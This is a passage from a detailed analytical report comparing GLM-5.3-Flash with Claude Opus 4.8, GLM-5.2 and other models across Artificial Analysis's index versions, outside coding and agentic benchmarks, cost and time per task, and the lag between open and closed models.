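| 4.3 (September) | 42 | 44 | – | 42 (version 4.3.2) | 51 |
| 5 (November) | 28 | 32 | – | – | – |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. Opus 4.8's 42 and GLM-5.3-Flash's 28 are on different scales, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure a difference between the models.

### What changed in the index

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of its index on 7 September, three days after version 4.2. The new version replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the simulated bank service with AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's own run of Zapier's benchmark on 657 private tasks. Artificial Analysis wanted the index to be closer to real work, harder to train for and less saturated. It described both September updates as early parts of version 5, which followed in late October.

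The table compares the two sets of weights. The figures for version 5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Test | What the model does | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | produces business documents from large project files | 15% | 15% | yes |
| GDPval-AA | produces office documents | 10% | – | no |
| AutomationBench-AA | updates records across business software | 5% | 5% | yes |
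| GDP.pdf | answers questions about long documents | 10% | 5% | no |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | works at a command line | 10% | 10% | no |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes open-source software | – | 15% | yes |
| SciCode | writes code for scientific problems | 10% | – | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | carries out research at a command line | – | 15% | no |
| CritPt | solves research problems in physics | 10% | 10% (harder subset) | yes |
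| AA-Omniscience | recalls facts or declines to answer | 15% | 15% | yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answers expert questions | 10% | 10% (revised set) | no |
| AA-LCR | reasons over long documents | 5% | – | no |

Tests with private tasks or answers made up 18 per cent of the index in August, 45 per cent in version 4.3 and 60 per cent in version 5. Training a model on public benchmark tasks would therefore have raised its score less with each version.

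### The tie with Opus 4.8 under version 4.3

GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on version 4.3, third among open-weight models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 shared first place with 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

Opus 4.8 also has a score of 42 on a Portuguese page from October, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*. The score must be from version 4.3.2, because the page lists AA-Briefcase v1.1, which that version introduced, and the original AA-Omniscience, which version 5 replaced. FlowHunt, which offers access to many models, gives the unrounded score as 41.8.

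Versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 have the same tests and weights, but they use different judges and a different formula for the Elo ratings, which determine a quarter of the index. GLM-5.2's rating on GDPval-AA, for example, was 1504 in Zhipu's August table and 1383 on the new scale. A shift of that size on a test with a 10 per cent weight would probably change the total by about 0.6 points. The two scores of 42 are therefore not exactly comparable, but the tie with Opus 4.8 seems to hold to within a point or two.

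GLM-5.3-Flash matched Opus 4.8 in August on an index of mostly public tasks, and matched it again when private tasks carried almost half the weight. This makes the August result more credible. If the model's August score had come largely from training on public tasks, it should have fallen behind. But the evidence is indirect, because the kinds of work in the index also changed.

One doubt remains because the August tie depended partly on GLM-5.3-Flash's high rating for office documents. Version 4.3 halved GDPval-AA's August weight but also included AA-Briefcase, so office documents counted for more overall than before.

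Anthropic's newer Opus 5 pulled further ahead. It led GLM-5.3-Flash by six points in August and by nine on version 4.3.

### An estimate for GLM-5.2

Artificial Analysis has published GLM-5.2's scores on the individual tests, which are enough to estimate its total under version 4.3. For AA-Briefcase, the methodology subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000. If the same conversion applies to GDPval-AA, GLM-5.2's ratings of 1383 and 1225 become 44 and 36 out of 100. With the other results from Artificial Analysis, the total is

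0.10 × 44 + 0.15 × 36 + 0.05 × 28 + 0.10 × (1 + 51 + 41 + 10 + 21) + 0.05 × 78 + 0.10 × 21 + 0.05 × 74 ≈ 33

The first three terms are GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA. The brackets contain Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam, GDP.pdf and CritPt. The last three terms are AA-LCR and the two AA-Omniscience measures. The estimate could be off by a point or two, mainly because the AA-Omniscience results come from a later edition of that test.

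GLM-5.3-Flash would then lead GLM-5.2 by about nine points, up from four in August. The harder tests therefore strengthen Zhipu's claim that the new model beats the old one.

Part of the lead may come from vision. In GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis sends every model the full text of the documents, but sends pictures of the pages only to models that accept images. GLM-5.2, which doesn't receive the pictures, met all the criteria in only 10.4 per cent of its attempts.

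### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as software, machine learning, security, hardware and media. Its developers revised the time limits, instructions and checks. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness, with a limit of 500 steps. The tests run in a separate container that the model cannot reach.

GLM-5.2 scored 1.0 per cent, or 2 of 198 attempts. Artificial Analysis had measured it at 77.9 per cent on version 2.1. GLM-5.2 also scored 1.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same tasks with updated checks, so faults in the original checks are unlikely to explain the low score.

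Opus 4.8 scored 21.7 per cent, according to FlowHunt, which corresponds to 43 of the 198 attempts. The figure is second-hand, but FlowHunt's index score for the same model agrees with Artificial Analysis's own. The gap of about 21 points is roughly four standard errors, even if each task counts only once. It is also close to the result on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Opus 4.8 solved about four times as many tasks as GLM-5.2.

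The announcement of version 4.3 does not include a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for GLM-5.3-Flash. Its near-tie with Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is not a reliable substitute, because GLM-5.2 also came close to Opus 4.8 on 2.1 and then solved almost nothing on 4.0. Command-line work therefore remains one of the weaker parts of Zhipu's case.

Newer closed models scored far higher than Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 59.1 per cent of attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 52.0 per cent and Opus 5 49.0 per cent.

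### AutomationBench on unseen tasks

Zhipu's score of 48.8 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash on AutomationBench probably comes from the 600 public tasks. If Zhipu's training mainly taught its models the traps in those tasks, the advantage should shrink on the 657 private ones.

| Model | Zhipu's table | Private tasks, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 41.0 | 48.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.2 | 62.2 |
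| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.8 | – |

The private scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) and date from July, while GLM-5.3's score dates from September. Artificial Analysis later listed GLM-5.2 at 28.4 instead of 27.8, which suggests that changes to the test in between made little difference.

The two columns use different scoring rules. Zapier gives a model no credit for a task unless it passes every check. Artificial Analysis divides the checks into objectives, which the model has to achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. The score for a task is the share of objectives achieved, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail.

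In the Meridian sales task, for example, a model that updates the right deal but emails only one of the two required teams would score two-thirds under Artificial Analysis's rules and zero under Zapier's. If it also emailed a wrong team, it would score zero under both.

Only the order of the models and the size of the gaps between them can therefore be compared across the public and private tasks, so GLM-5.3's score of 62.2 on the private tasks doesn't mean that it did better on them than on the public ones. GLM-5.3 led Opus 4.8 by 7.2 points in Zhipu's table and by 13.7 on the private tasks. The standard error of the 13.7-point lead is at most 2.8 points, so that lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 also grew, from 22 points to 34.

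Zhipu's newer post-training therefore seems to have given GLM-5.3 skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash probably benefited too, since the two models scored almost the same in Zhipu's table. However, GLM-5.3-Flash has a different base model and might not generalise as well, so the similar scores are weaker evidence than a private score for GLM-5.3-Flash itself.

Partial credit may also overstate the ability of models that finish most but not all of a routine. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent under Artificial Analysis's rules but completed only 41.6 per cent of the tasks in full. A company that wants to automate a routine will usually care more about the full-completion rate, which the announcement does not give for GLM-5.3.

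Some of GLM-5.3's progress may come from breaking fewer rules. In July, Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 broke guardrails considerably more often than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored about ten points higher. Opus 4.8 had one of the lower violation rates, averaging 0.55 per task.

On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Opus 4.8 was 0.1 points behind the leader in July. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had reached 79.3 per cent, so beating Opus 4.8 meant much less than it had in the summer.

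### Version 5 and the score of 28

In version 5, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the index. Several changes removed easy material. The new version of CritPt leaves out 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly by removing those that most models could answer.

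A model can now be fairly strong and still score below 30. Raschka, whose gallery of model architectures also tracks the index, gives the example of Mistral Large 4. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge, for an average of 26.

Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3-Flash a score of 28 at max effort, above the median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. It gave the larger GLM-5.3 a score of 32 at max effort but only 23 at low effort, so changing the effort level made a bigger difference than choosing the larger model. GLM-5.3 led by four points at max effort even though it cannot read images. The revised Humanity's Last Exam includes 272 questions with an image, which models like GLM-5.3 have to answer from the text alone.

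Artificial Analysis has no version 5 total for either of the models in Zhipu's claim. It has marked both as deprecated, as its page *Claude Opus 4.8* shows for Anthropic's model, and recommends their successors. Older models often lack a version 5 total. In Raschka's gallery, only 15 of the 87 models with an Artificial Analysis page had one on 2 November.

GLM-5.2 would almost certainly score lower than GLM-5.3-Flash. Its known results cover 60 per cent of the version 5 weights and add up to about 15 points. To reach 28, it would need to average 32 per cent on the three tests it has not taken (FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and the harder CritPt problems). That is unlikely, because it solved 1 per cent of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

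It is unclear whether GLM-5.3-Flash or Opus 4.8 is ahead on version 5 of the index. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, where GLM-5.3-Flash led by 191 Elo points, which gave it about one point on version 4.3. The two new agentic tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, make up 30 per cent of the index. A ten-point lead on both would add three points to either model's total, enough to break the tie.

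### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0 is the most important of the new tests for Zhipu's coding claim. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, developed the test's 132 tasks with open-source maintainers. Each task requires a change to a real project, and the grade depends on whether a maintainer would accept the change.

A change can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. FrontierCode therefore combines hidden tests with criteria that a language model judges. Failing any blocking criterion reduces the score to zero, while other failures only lower it. An attempt also scores zero if a scanner finds that the tested model looked up the solution.

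Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts per task and up to 500 turns per attempt. It has not tested GLM-5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, and its page for Opus 4.8 lists no result either. The total score for GLM-5.3-Flash gives only a rough upper limit of about a third for its average across FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. This limit assumes that GLM-5.3-Flash scored at least as many points as GLM-5.2 on the tests Artificial Analysis has run on GLM-5.2.

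Zhipu's best coding result, the 17-point gain over GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE, came from a test that only checks how the program behaves. FrontierCode tests whether the code is good enough to merge, but there are no scores for the older models, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.3-Flash compares with them.

### Cost per task

GLM-5.3-Flash's list prices have not changed since August, but its cost per task is more than six times as high.

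| Model | August (4.1.1) | September or October (4.3) | November (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.09 | $0.25 | $0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.68 | – | $5.01 |
| Opus 4.8 | $1.80 (July, version 4.1) | $4.08 (version 4.3.2) | – |

The cause is the amount of text the model reads. For version 5, it read 9.74 billion tokens and wrote 124 million, down from 150 million written in August. Its input in August cost about $63, which covers at most 2.1 billion tokens, assuming all of it was repeated text billed at the discounted rate of $0.03 per million. The model therefore read at least 4.6 times as much for version 5.

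Long sessions have this effect because the model rereads the record at every step, and in Terminal-Bench 4.0 Artificial Analysis does not let the harness shorten or summarise it. If each step adds k tokens, a session of n steps makes the model read about

k × n² / 2

tokens in total. With 500 new tokens per step, 200 steps add up to 10 million tokens and 400 steps to 40 million. At GLM-5.3-Flash's discounted rate, the cost rises from 30 cents to $1.20, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the cost. Terminal-Bench-Science allows up to 1,000 steps, whereas the August version of Terminal-Bench allowed 250.

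GLM-5.3-Flash is still much cheaper than its competitors at similar scores. Under version 4.3, it and Opus 4.8 both scored 42, but Opus 4.8 cost about 16 times as much per task, compared with 20 times in the summer. GPT-5.6 Terra also scored 42 and cost $1.40 per task, 5.6 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.18 but scored 38. Under version 5, GLM-5.3 scores four points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash and costs almost nine times as much.

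### Time per task

GLM-5.3-Flash is low-priced but slow. In late November, it took an average of 42.7 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13.8 minutes for comparable models. Artificial Analysis calculates this time by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed. This leaves out the time that programs take to run, so a real task could take longer.

Harder tests explain much of the increase in time per task since August. GLM-5.3 took about 14 minutes per task under version 4.3.2 and 26.5 minutes under version 5. GLM-5.3-Flash's time probably rose by a similar amount. It would have needed roughly 14 minutes per task in August if it wrote as much per task as GLM-5.2.

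Server speed also matters. Earlier in November, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash* reported 37.8 minutes for the same score and the same 124 million tokens, so slower service must explain the later increase. GLM-5.3-Flash also wrote only 17 per cent more in total than the median model but took three times as long per task. Low speed is probably the main reason, although the model may also write unusually long answers on the most heavily weighted tests.

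These times are for Zhipu's own service, which delivered 52 tokens per second in late November. At that speed, the model generates about 133,000 tokens in 42.7 minutes. A host running it at 150 tokens per second would finish the same work in about 15 minutes.

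## September to December 2026: other outside tests of coding and agentic work

By the start of October, two more groups had each tested GLM-5.3-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, using the same rules for all three models. The evaluation company Vals AI ran them on three coding benchmarks. The Ruby on Rails project, which maintains a toolkit for building web applications, ran them on a small test of its own. The scores below are percentages of tasks or attempts that passed, and include Anthropic's newer Opus 5 for comparison.

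| Test | Evaluator | Date | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Vals AI | 1 September | 92.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Vals AI | 1 September | 80.5 | 69.5 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Agents on Rails | Ruby on Rails | 2 September | 83 | 67 | 79 | 92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Vals AI | 1 October | 62.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 84.6 |

GLM-5.3-Flash beat GLM-5.2 on three of the four tests and beat Opus 4.8 on two. It lost to both models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the only one of the four that is also in Zhipu's launch table.

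### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model has to change a project's code to resolve an issue, which is a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Automatic tests check whether the change works. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), every model ran in mini-SWE-agent with a single tool, the command line.

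GLM-5.3-Flash solved 460 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 443 and GLM-5.2 solved 414. GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is a little under two standard errors. Apart from the token limit, Vals AI used the default settings chosen by each model's maker. This probably favoured GLM-5.3-Flash, because its default effort level is its highest.

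The tasks vary in how long they would take a programmer.

| Time needed | Tasks | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 minutes | 194 | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 92% | 82% | 88% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| over 4 hours | 3 | 100% | 67% | 67% |

GLM-5.3-Flash and Opus 4.8 were level on the shortest tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash was ahead on the longer ones. However, only 45 tasks would take more than an hour, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed five more of those than Opus 4.8.

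This is the closest outside check on Zhipu's DeepSWE result, since both tests use the same harness and require changes to existing projects. It supports Zhipu's finding that GLM-5.3-Flash is clearly better than GLM-5.2 at such work. However, DeepSWE's tasks are newer and larger, and SWE-bench Verified has a serious weakness.

SWE-bench Verified's tasks and their solutions have been public for years, which weakens it as a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning models have seen some of its material in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A model that passes such a test may have remembered details of the original fix that the issue never mentioned. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels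 the benchmark "Flawed".

The larger GLM-5.3 scored 95.4 per cent, 12.6 points more than GLM-5.2. The two models share a base model, so pretraining data can't explain the difference. Zhipu's later training must have improved the model's skill or exposed it to material similar to the test. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new base model, so solutions memorised in pretraining could have raised its score.

The benchmark also leaves little room for higher scores. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on it. GLM-5.3-Flash failed 40 tasks, more than two and a half times as many as Opus 5, although their scores differ by only five percentage points.

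GLM-5.3-Flash cost about two cents per task and Opus 4.8 cost $1.92, nearly 100 times as much. Their list prices are much closer than that. One reason for the larger gap is that Opus 4.8 processed twice as many tokens. Zhipu's launch discount may be another, because GLM-5.3-Flash's 793,000 tokens per task would have cost 2.4 cents at Cloudflare's lowest rate even with no output. Opus 4.8 cost much less in Claude Code, at $0.67 per task, but scored 2.8 points lower there.

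GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 64 minutes per task, the longest time Vals AI recorded for any model on this benchmark, while Opus 4.8 averaged nine and a half. At the 50 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, writing text would account for at most about 33 minutes of that, because two cents buys no more than about 100,000 output tokens, even at half price. Zhipu's service was probably slower than this rate in the days after the launch.

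### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench consists of programming puzzles from the competition sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model reads a problem with a few example inputs and outputs, then writes a Python program that has to pass hidden tests. LiveCodeBench isn't an agentic benchmark, because the model doesn't explore a project and can't run its program and correct it.

In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scores 11 points higher than GLM-5.2 and 7.3 points lower than Opus 4.8. The benchmark's current version has over 1,000 problems. If Vals AI used all of them, the standard error of the difference from Opus 4.8 is about 1.6 points, so the deficit is very unlikely to be due to chance.

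The gain over GLM-5.2 is less impressive than it looks, because GLM-5.2 did unusually badly. Zhipu's older GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 all scored between 81.0 and 82.2 per cent, slightly more than GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scored 86.6. GLM-5.3-Flash makes up most of GLM-5.2's drop, and the larger GLM-5.3 scored within a tenth of a point of it. It isn't clear why GLM-5.2 dropped so far. Its answers were long, averaging about 30,000 tokens, but GLM-5.3-Flash's were almost as long.

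Opus 4.8 used about 14,000 tokens per problem, half as many as GLM-5.3-Flash. If nearly all of these were output tokens, a problem cost 34 cents with Opus 4.8 and 1.4 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash at list prices, or about 24 times as much with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's output price per token is 50 times GLM-5.3-Flash's, so on short problems with little to reread, GLM-5.3-Flash's extra reasoning uses up about half of its price advantage.

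Vals AI has retired this benchmark too. It was supposed to keep adding problems newer than the models' training data, but the current set ends in 2025. Almost every leading model scores between 80 and 90 per cent on it.

### A repeat of Terminal-Bench 2.1

In Zhipu's own test of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 3.3 points higher than GLM-5.2 and almost the same as Opus 4.8. In Vals AI's run of the same benchmark, it scored 4.9 points lower than GLM-5.2 and 9.0 points lower than Opus 4.8.

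| Model | Zhipu's figure | Zhipu's settings | Vals AI (Terminus 2) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.3 | Claude Code, 6 hours | 62.9 | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | Claude Code, 6 hours | 71.5 | 16.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | Terminus 2, 4 hours | 67.8 | 13.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | Terminus 2, 4 hours | 71.9 | 13.1 |

All four models scored much lower at Vals AI. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were run in the same harness, so most of their 13-point drop probably comes from the time limit. Vals AI also uses a time limit, and its runs were short, averaging 14 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 16 minutes for GLM-5.3-Flash. Its score for Opus 4.8 is close to the 74.6 on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which has a margin of 2.4 points. But Artificial Analysis had measured GLM-5.2 at 77.9 per cent, so Vals AI's figures are at the low end even among outside measurements.

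Other results from the same run also suggest that slow models lose points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 57.7 per cent, 20 points below the older and cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12 points below DeepSeek V4 Flash. In both pairs, the stronger model took longer per task.

GLM-5.3-Flash lost about eight points more than GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 did. Speed may be part of the reason, but GLM-5.3-Flash used a million tokens per task, almost 50% more than GLM-5.2, so a slow server doesn't fully explain the drop. The change of harness may also have contributed. Terminus 2 requires each reply to be in JSON, a strict format for structured data, and when a reply breaks the format, the harness sends a warning and the model has to try again. A model that often got the format wrong would use many tokens and run out of time. Vals AI hasn't published a count of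 these errors, so this is a guess.

The difference from GLM-5.2 could also be chance. Vals AI's percentages are all multiples of 1/267, which implies three attempts at each of the 89 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 168 attempts, GLM-5.2 passed 181 and Opus 4.8 passed 192. The standard error of the difference between two models would be about four points if every attempt were independent, and about seven if repeated attempts at a task always had the same outcome. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, so GLM-5.3-Flash is around one standard error behind GLM-5.2 and between one and two behind Opus 4.8.

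After the repeat, Terminal-Bench 2.1 no longer supports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3-Flash consistently outperforms GLM-5.2, since Zhipu's lead was only three tasks and came from a comparison across harnesses. The repeat doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is the better model, either. Zhipu's result is more relevant to customers who run an agent overnight, while Vals AI's is more relevant to those who need a repair within 15 minutes.

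GLM-5.3-Flash was still the cheapest of the three, at $0.03 per task compared with $0.43 for GLM-5.2 and $2.41 for Opus 4.8. Per solved task, Opus 4.8 cost about 70 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash.

### The Ruby on Rails test

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports a test by specialists in one kind of programming. The test has 21 small tasks in Writebook, a web application for publishing books. Each model attempts every task three times, and each attempt is graded by hidden checks of whether the change works.

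GLM-5.3-Flash passed 52 of 63 attempts, Opus 4.8 about 50 and GLM-5.2 about 42. The lead of about two attempts over Opus 4.8 is too small to be meaningful on a test this size. The lead of about ten over GLM-5.2 is stronger evidence, but with only 21 different tasks it is between one and two standard errors. SWE-bench Verified also puts GLM-5.3-Flash ahead of GLM-5.2.

Kryukov and Petrov tested GLM-5.3-Flash twice, so its score is better supported than the others. They first tested it as Ox Alpha, during its anonymous preview, and ran all 63 attempts again after Zhipu revealed the model's name. The results matched, which suggests that Zhipu released much the same model that developers had tried for free.

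Default effort levels may have helped GLM-5.3-Flash here as well. Ruby on Rails (2026) states that every model runs at its provider's default. The test included Opus 4.8 because some developers had found it better than Opus 5, but Opus 5 passed 92 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 passed 79 per cent.

The 63 attempts with GLM-5.3-Flash cost $3.31 in total, or about six cents per success. Opus 5 cost $120, or just over $2 per success. Grok 4.6 had the same score as GLM-5.3-Flash but cost 15 times as much.

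Code can pass the checks without being what a Rails programmer would write. Each task has an ideal solution that uses a particular built-in Rails function, but a model can often pass by writing its own version, and the test doesn't deduct anything for the duplication. The models that Kryukov and Petrov tested before September came up with the intended function unprompted in only 8 to 35 per cent of runs. The two leading models had also begun to reach the test's ceiling, and the Rails team was preparing larger and more realistic tasks.

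*LLM Benchmarks* (2026), by the developer AkitaOnRails, includes a three-part test in which a model builds a program, runs it to check it and then reviews its own work, with points for honesty. Opus 4.8 scored 93 and the best model scored 96. The post dates from 15 August, so its GLM result is for the larger GLM-5.3, though it could easily be mistaken for a GLM-5.3-Flash result.

### Much longer projects

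All the tests so far consist mostly of tasks a good programmer could finish in a day, many in under an hour. FrontierSWE's tasks are much longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September version, which has 34 tasks, twice as many as the first, and gives the model up to 20 hours for each. In one task, the model rewrites Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. In others, it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity or trains a model to forecast the weather.

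Every model runs at maximum effort in the benchmark's own simple harness, Proximus, and attempts each task five times. The new version also has a clearer score than the "dominance" measure on which GLM-5.2 almost tied with Opus 4.8 in June. Each attempt scores between 0 and 100 per cent, and the headline figure is the average over all attempts and tasks, so it doesn't depend on which other models are compared.

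A site that copies scores from elsewhere lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 18.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5. Those figures are unconfirmed, and even correct figures wouldn't be enough to test Zhipu's claim without scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. If they are right, GLM-5.3-Flash, which is five points behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified, has less than a third of the leader's score on long projects.

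### How the same model can be both close and far behind

A gap of that kind is quite possible, and simple arithmetic accounts for part of it. Suppose a task has n stages that all have to succeed, and a model completes each stage with probability p. Its chance of finishing the task is

p^n

A model that completes each stage with probability p = 0.99 finishes a ten-stage task 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model with p = 0.98. With 100 stages and the same values of p, the chances fall to 37 and 13 per cent, so the better model succeeds almost three times as often.

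Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes, and FrontierSWE gives credit for unfinished work. But recovering from mistakes is a skill that short tests hardly measure, so it may widen the gap on longer ones. The June results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.8 on several shorter tests but only half as high on the much longer SWE-Marathon.

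Task length can't fully explain how GLM-5.3-Flash compares with Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3-Flash did better relative to Opus 4.8 on the longer tasks than on the short ones, but it was well behind on LiveCodeBench, where every problem is short.

The age of the tasks also matters. Weaker models gain the most from having seen an old public task in training, because the strongest would have solved it anyway. No model has this help on new or private tasks, so the differences between models are larger there. GLM-5.3-Flash's best outside coding result is on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are among the oldest in regular use, and this is a reason not to rely too heavily on that result. The Rails test is newer and gave a similar ranking, but it is very small.

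Saturation also narrows the remaining differences between models on SWE-bench Verified, where ten models scored between 92 and 97 per cent at Vals AI. Eight of them, all but GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are also listed in the same version on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where they scored between 71 and 86 per cent.

Models have different strengths, and a test's rules can favour one model over another. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 11 points lower than GLM-5.3-Flash on SWE-bench Verified but nearly 15 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both tests involve working on code through a command line, but neither result is a good guide to the other.

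### Older leaderboards and combined rankings

Several well-known leaderboards have results for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 that predate the release of GLM-5.3-Flash. These include the DeepSWE results from 20 June that theanonymousone shared, the launch results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, and the votes on Code Arena's web development leaderboard. GLM-5.2 had a Code Arena rating of 1593 in June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Only Claude Fable 5 was ahead, at 1654, a lead that corresponds to winning 59 per cent of comparisons with GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 already outranked Opus 4.8 there, a newer model could pass Opus 4.8 without being any better than GLM-5.2.

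Some websites fill such gaps by combining any scores they can find into a single ranking. These rankings are unreliable for this comparison because different sources give the same model very different scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Zhipu gives GLM-5.3-Flash 84.3 and Opus 4.8 85.0, while Vals AI gives them 62.9 and 71.9. A site that used Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.3-Flash and Vals AI's for Opus 4.8 would show GLM-5.3-Flash 12 points ahead, and the opposite choice would put it 22 points behind. The maker's figure is often easier to collect. *Add evaluation results*, a proposal on Hugging Face to record Zhipu's scores on the model's page, would make the 84.3 even easier to copy.

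Missing scores can reverse a ranking even if every number is accurate. GLM-5.3-Flash averages 78.5 on Vals AI's three tests, and Opus 4.8 averages 82.8. If a site had no Terminal-Bench score for GLM-5.3-Flash and averaged its other two scores, its average would be 86.3, above Opus 4.8's three-test average. Opus 4.8 is still ahead when both models are averaged over the same two tests.

Filling the blank with an estimate isn't much safer. Sites that do this usually predict the missing score from a model's other results, which works only if models that do well on some benchmarks also do well on the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second on SWE-bench Verified at Vals AI with 96.4 per cent, but scored 54.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, less than GLM-5.3-Flash. A prediction from its SWE-bench Verified score would have put it near the top of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

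## What the results say about the gap between open and closed models

The tie between GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 provides little evidence about the gap between the best open and closed models, because in August Opus 4.8 was no longer the best closed model and GLM-5.3-Flash was not the best open one. GLM-5.3 scored higher that month, and in September it and Kimi K3 were both two points ahead. The tie is better evidence of how soon an open model can do the work of a particular closed model, and at what price.

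Two common measures of the distance between open and closed models are the score gap, which is the number of points between two models on the same day, and the time lag, which is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. When closed models improve quickly, the score gap can grow even if the open model stays three months behind.

### Ninety days behind Opus 4.8

GLM-5.3-Flash and Opus 4.8 both score 57 on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash 90 days later, on 26 August. No earlier closed model had scored as high as Opus 4.8, so the tie implies that open models lag closed ones by 90 days on this index.

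The 90-day gap is measured against Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already replaced. Opus 5 came out in July, and it led GLM-5.3-Flash by six points on the day Zhipu released its model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), calculated that Anthropic and OpenAI had between them released a new model every 51 days on average since the rise of coding agents in 2025. At that pace, when a developer matches a three-month-old closed model, a newer one will usually be on sale already.

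Another open model, Kimi K3, reached this level before GLM-5.3-Flash. The Chinese company Moonshot announced it on 16 July, 49 days after Opus 4.8 came out. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, one point more than Opus 4.8 had on the version then in use. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted Kimi K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu's model, which followed in August, is at about the same level and much cheaper.

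The 90-day figure is also fragile, because a small change in the score can change which closed model counts as the first to reach it.

| GLM-5.3-Flash's level | First closed model to reach it | Release date | Time lag on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly above Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 78 days |
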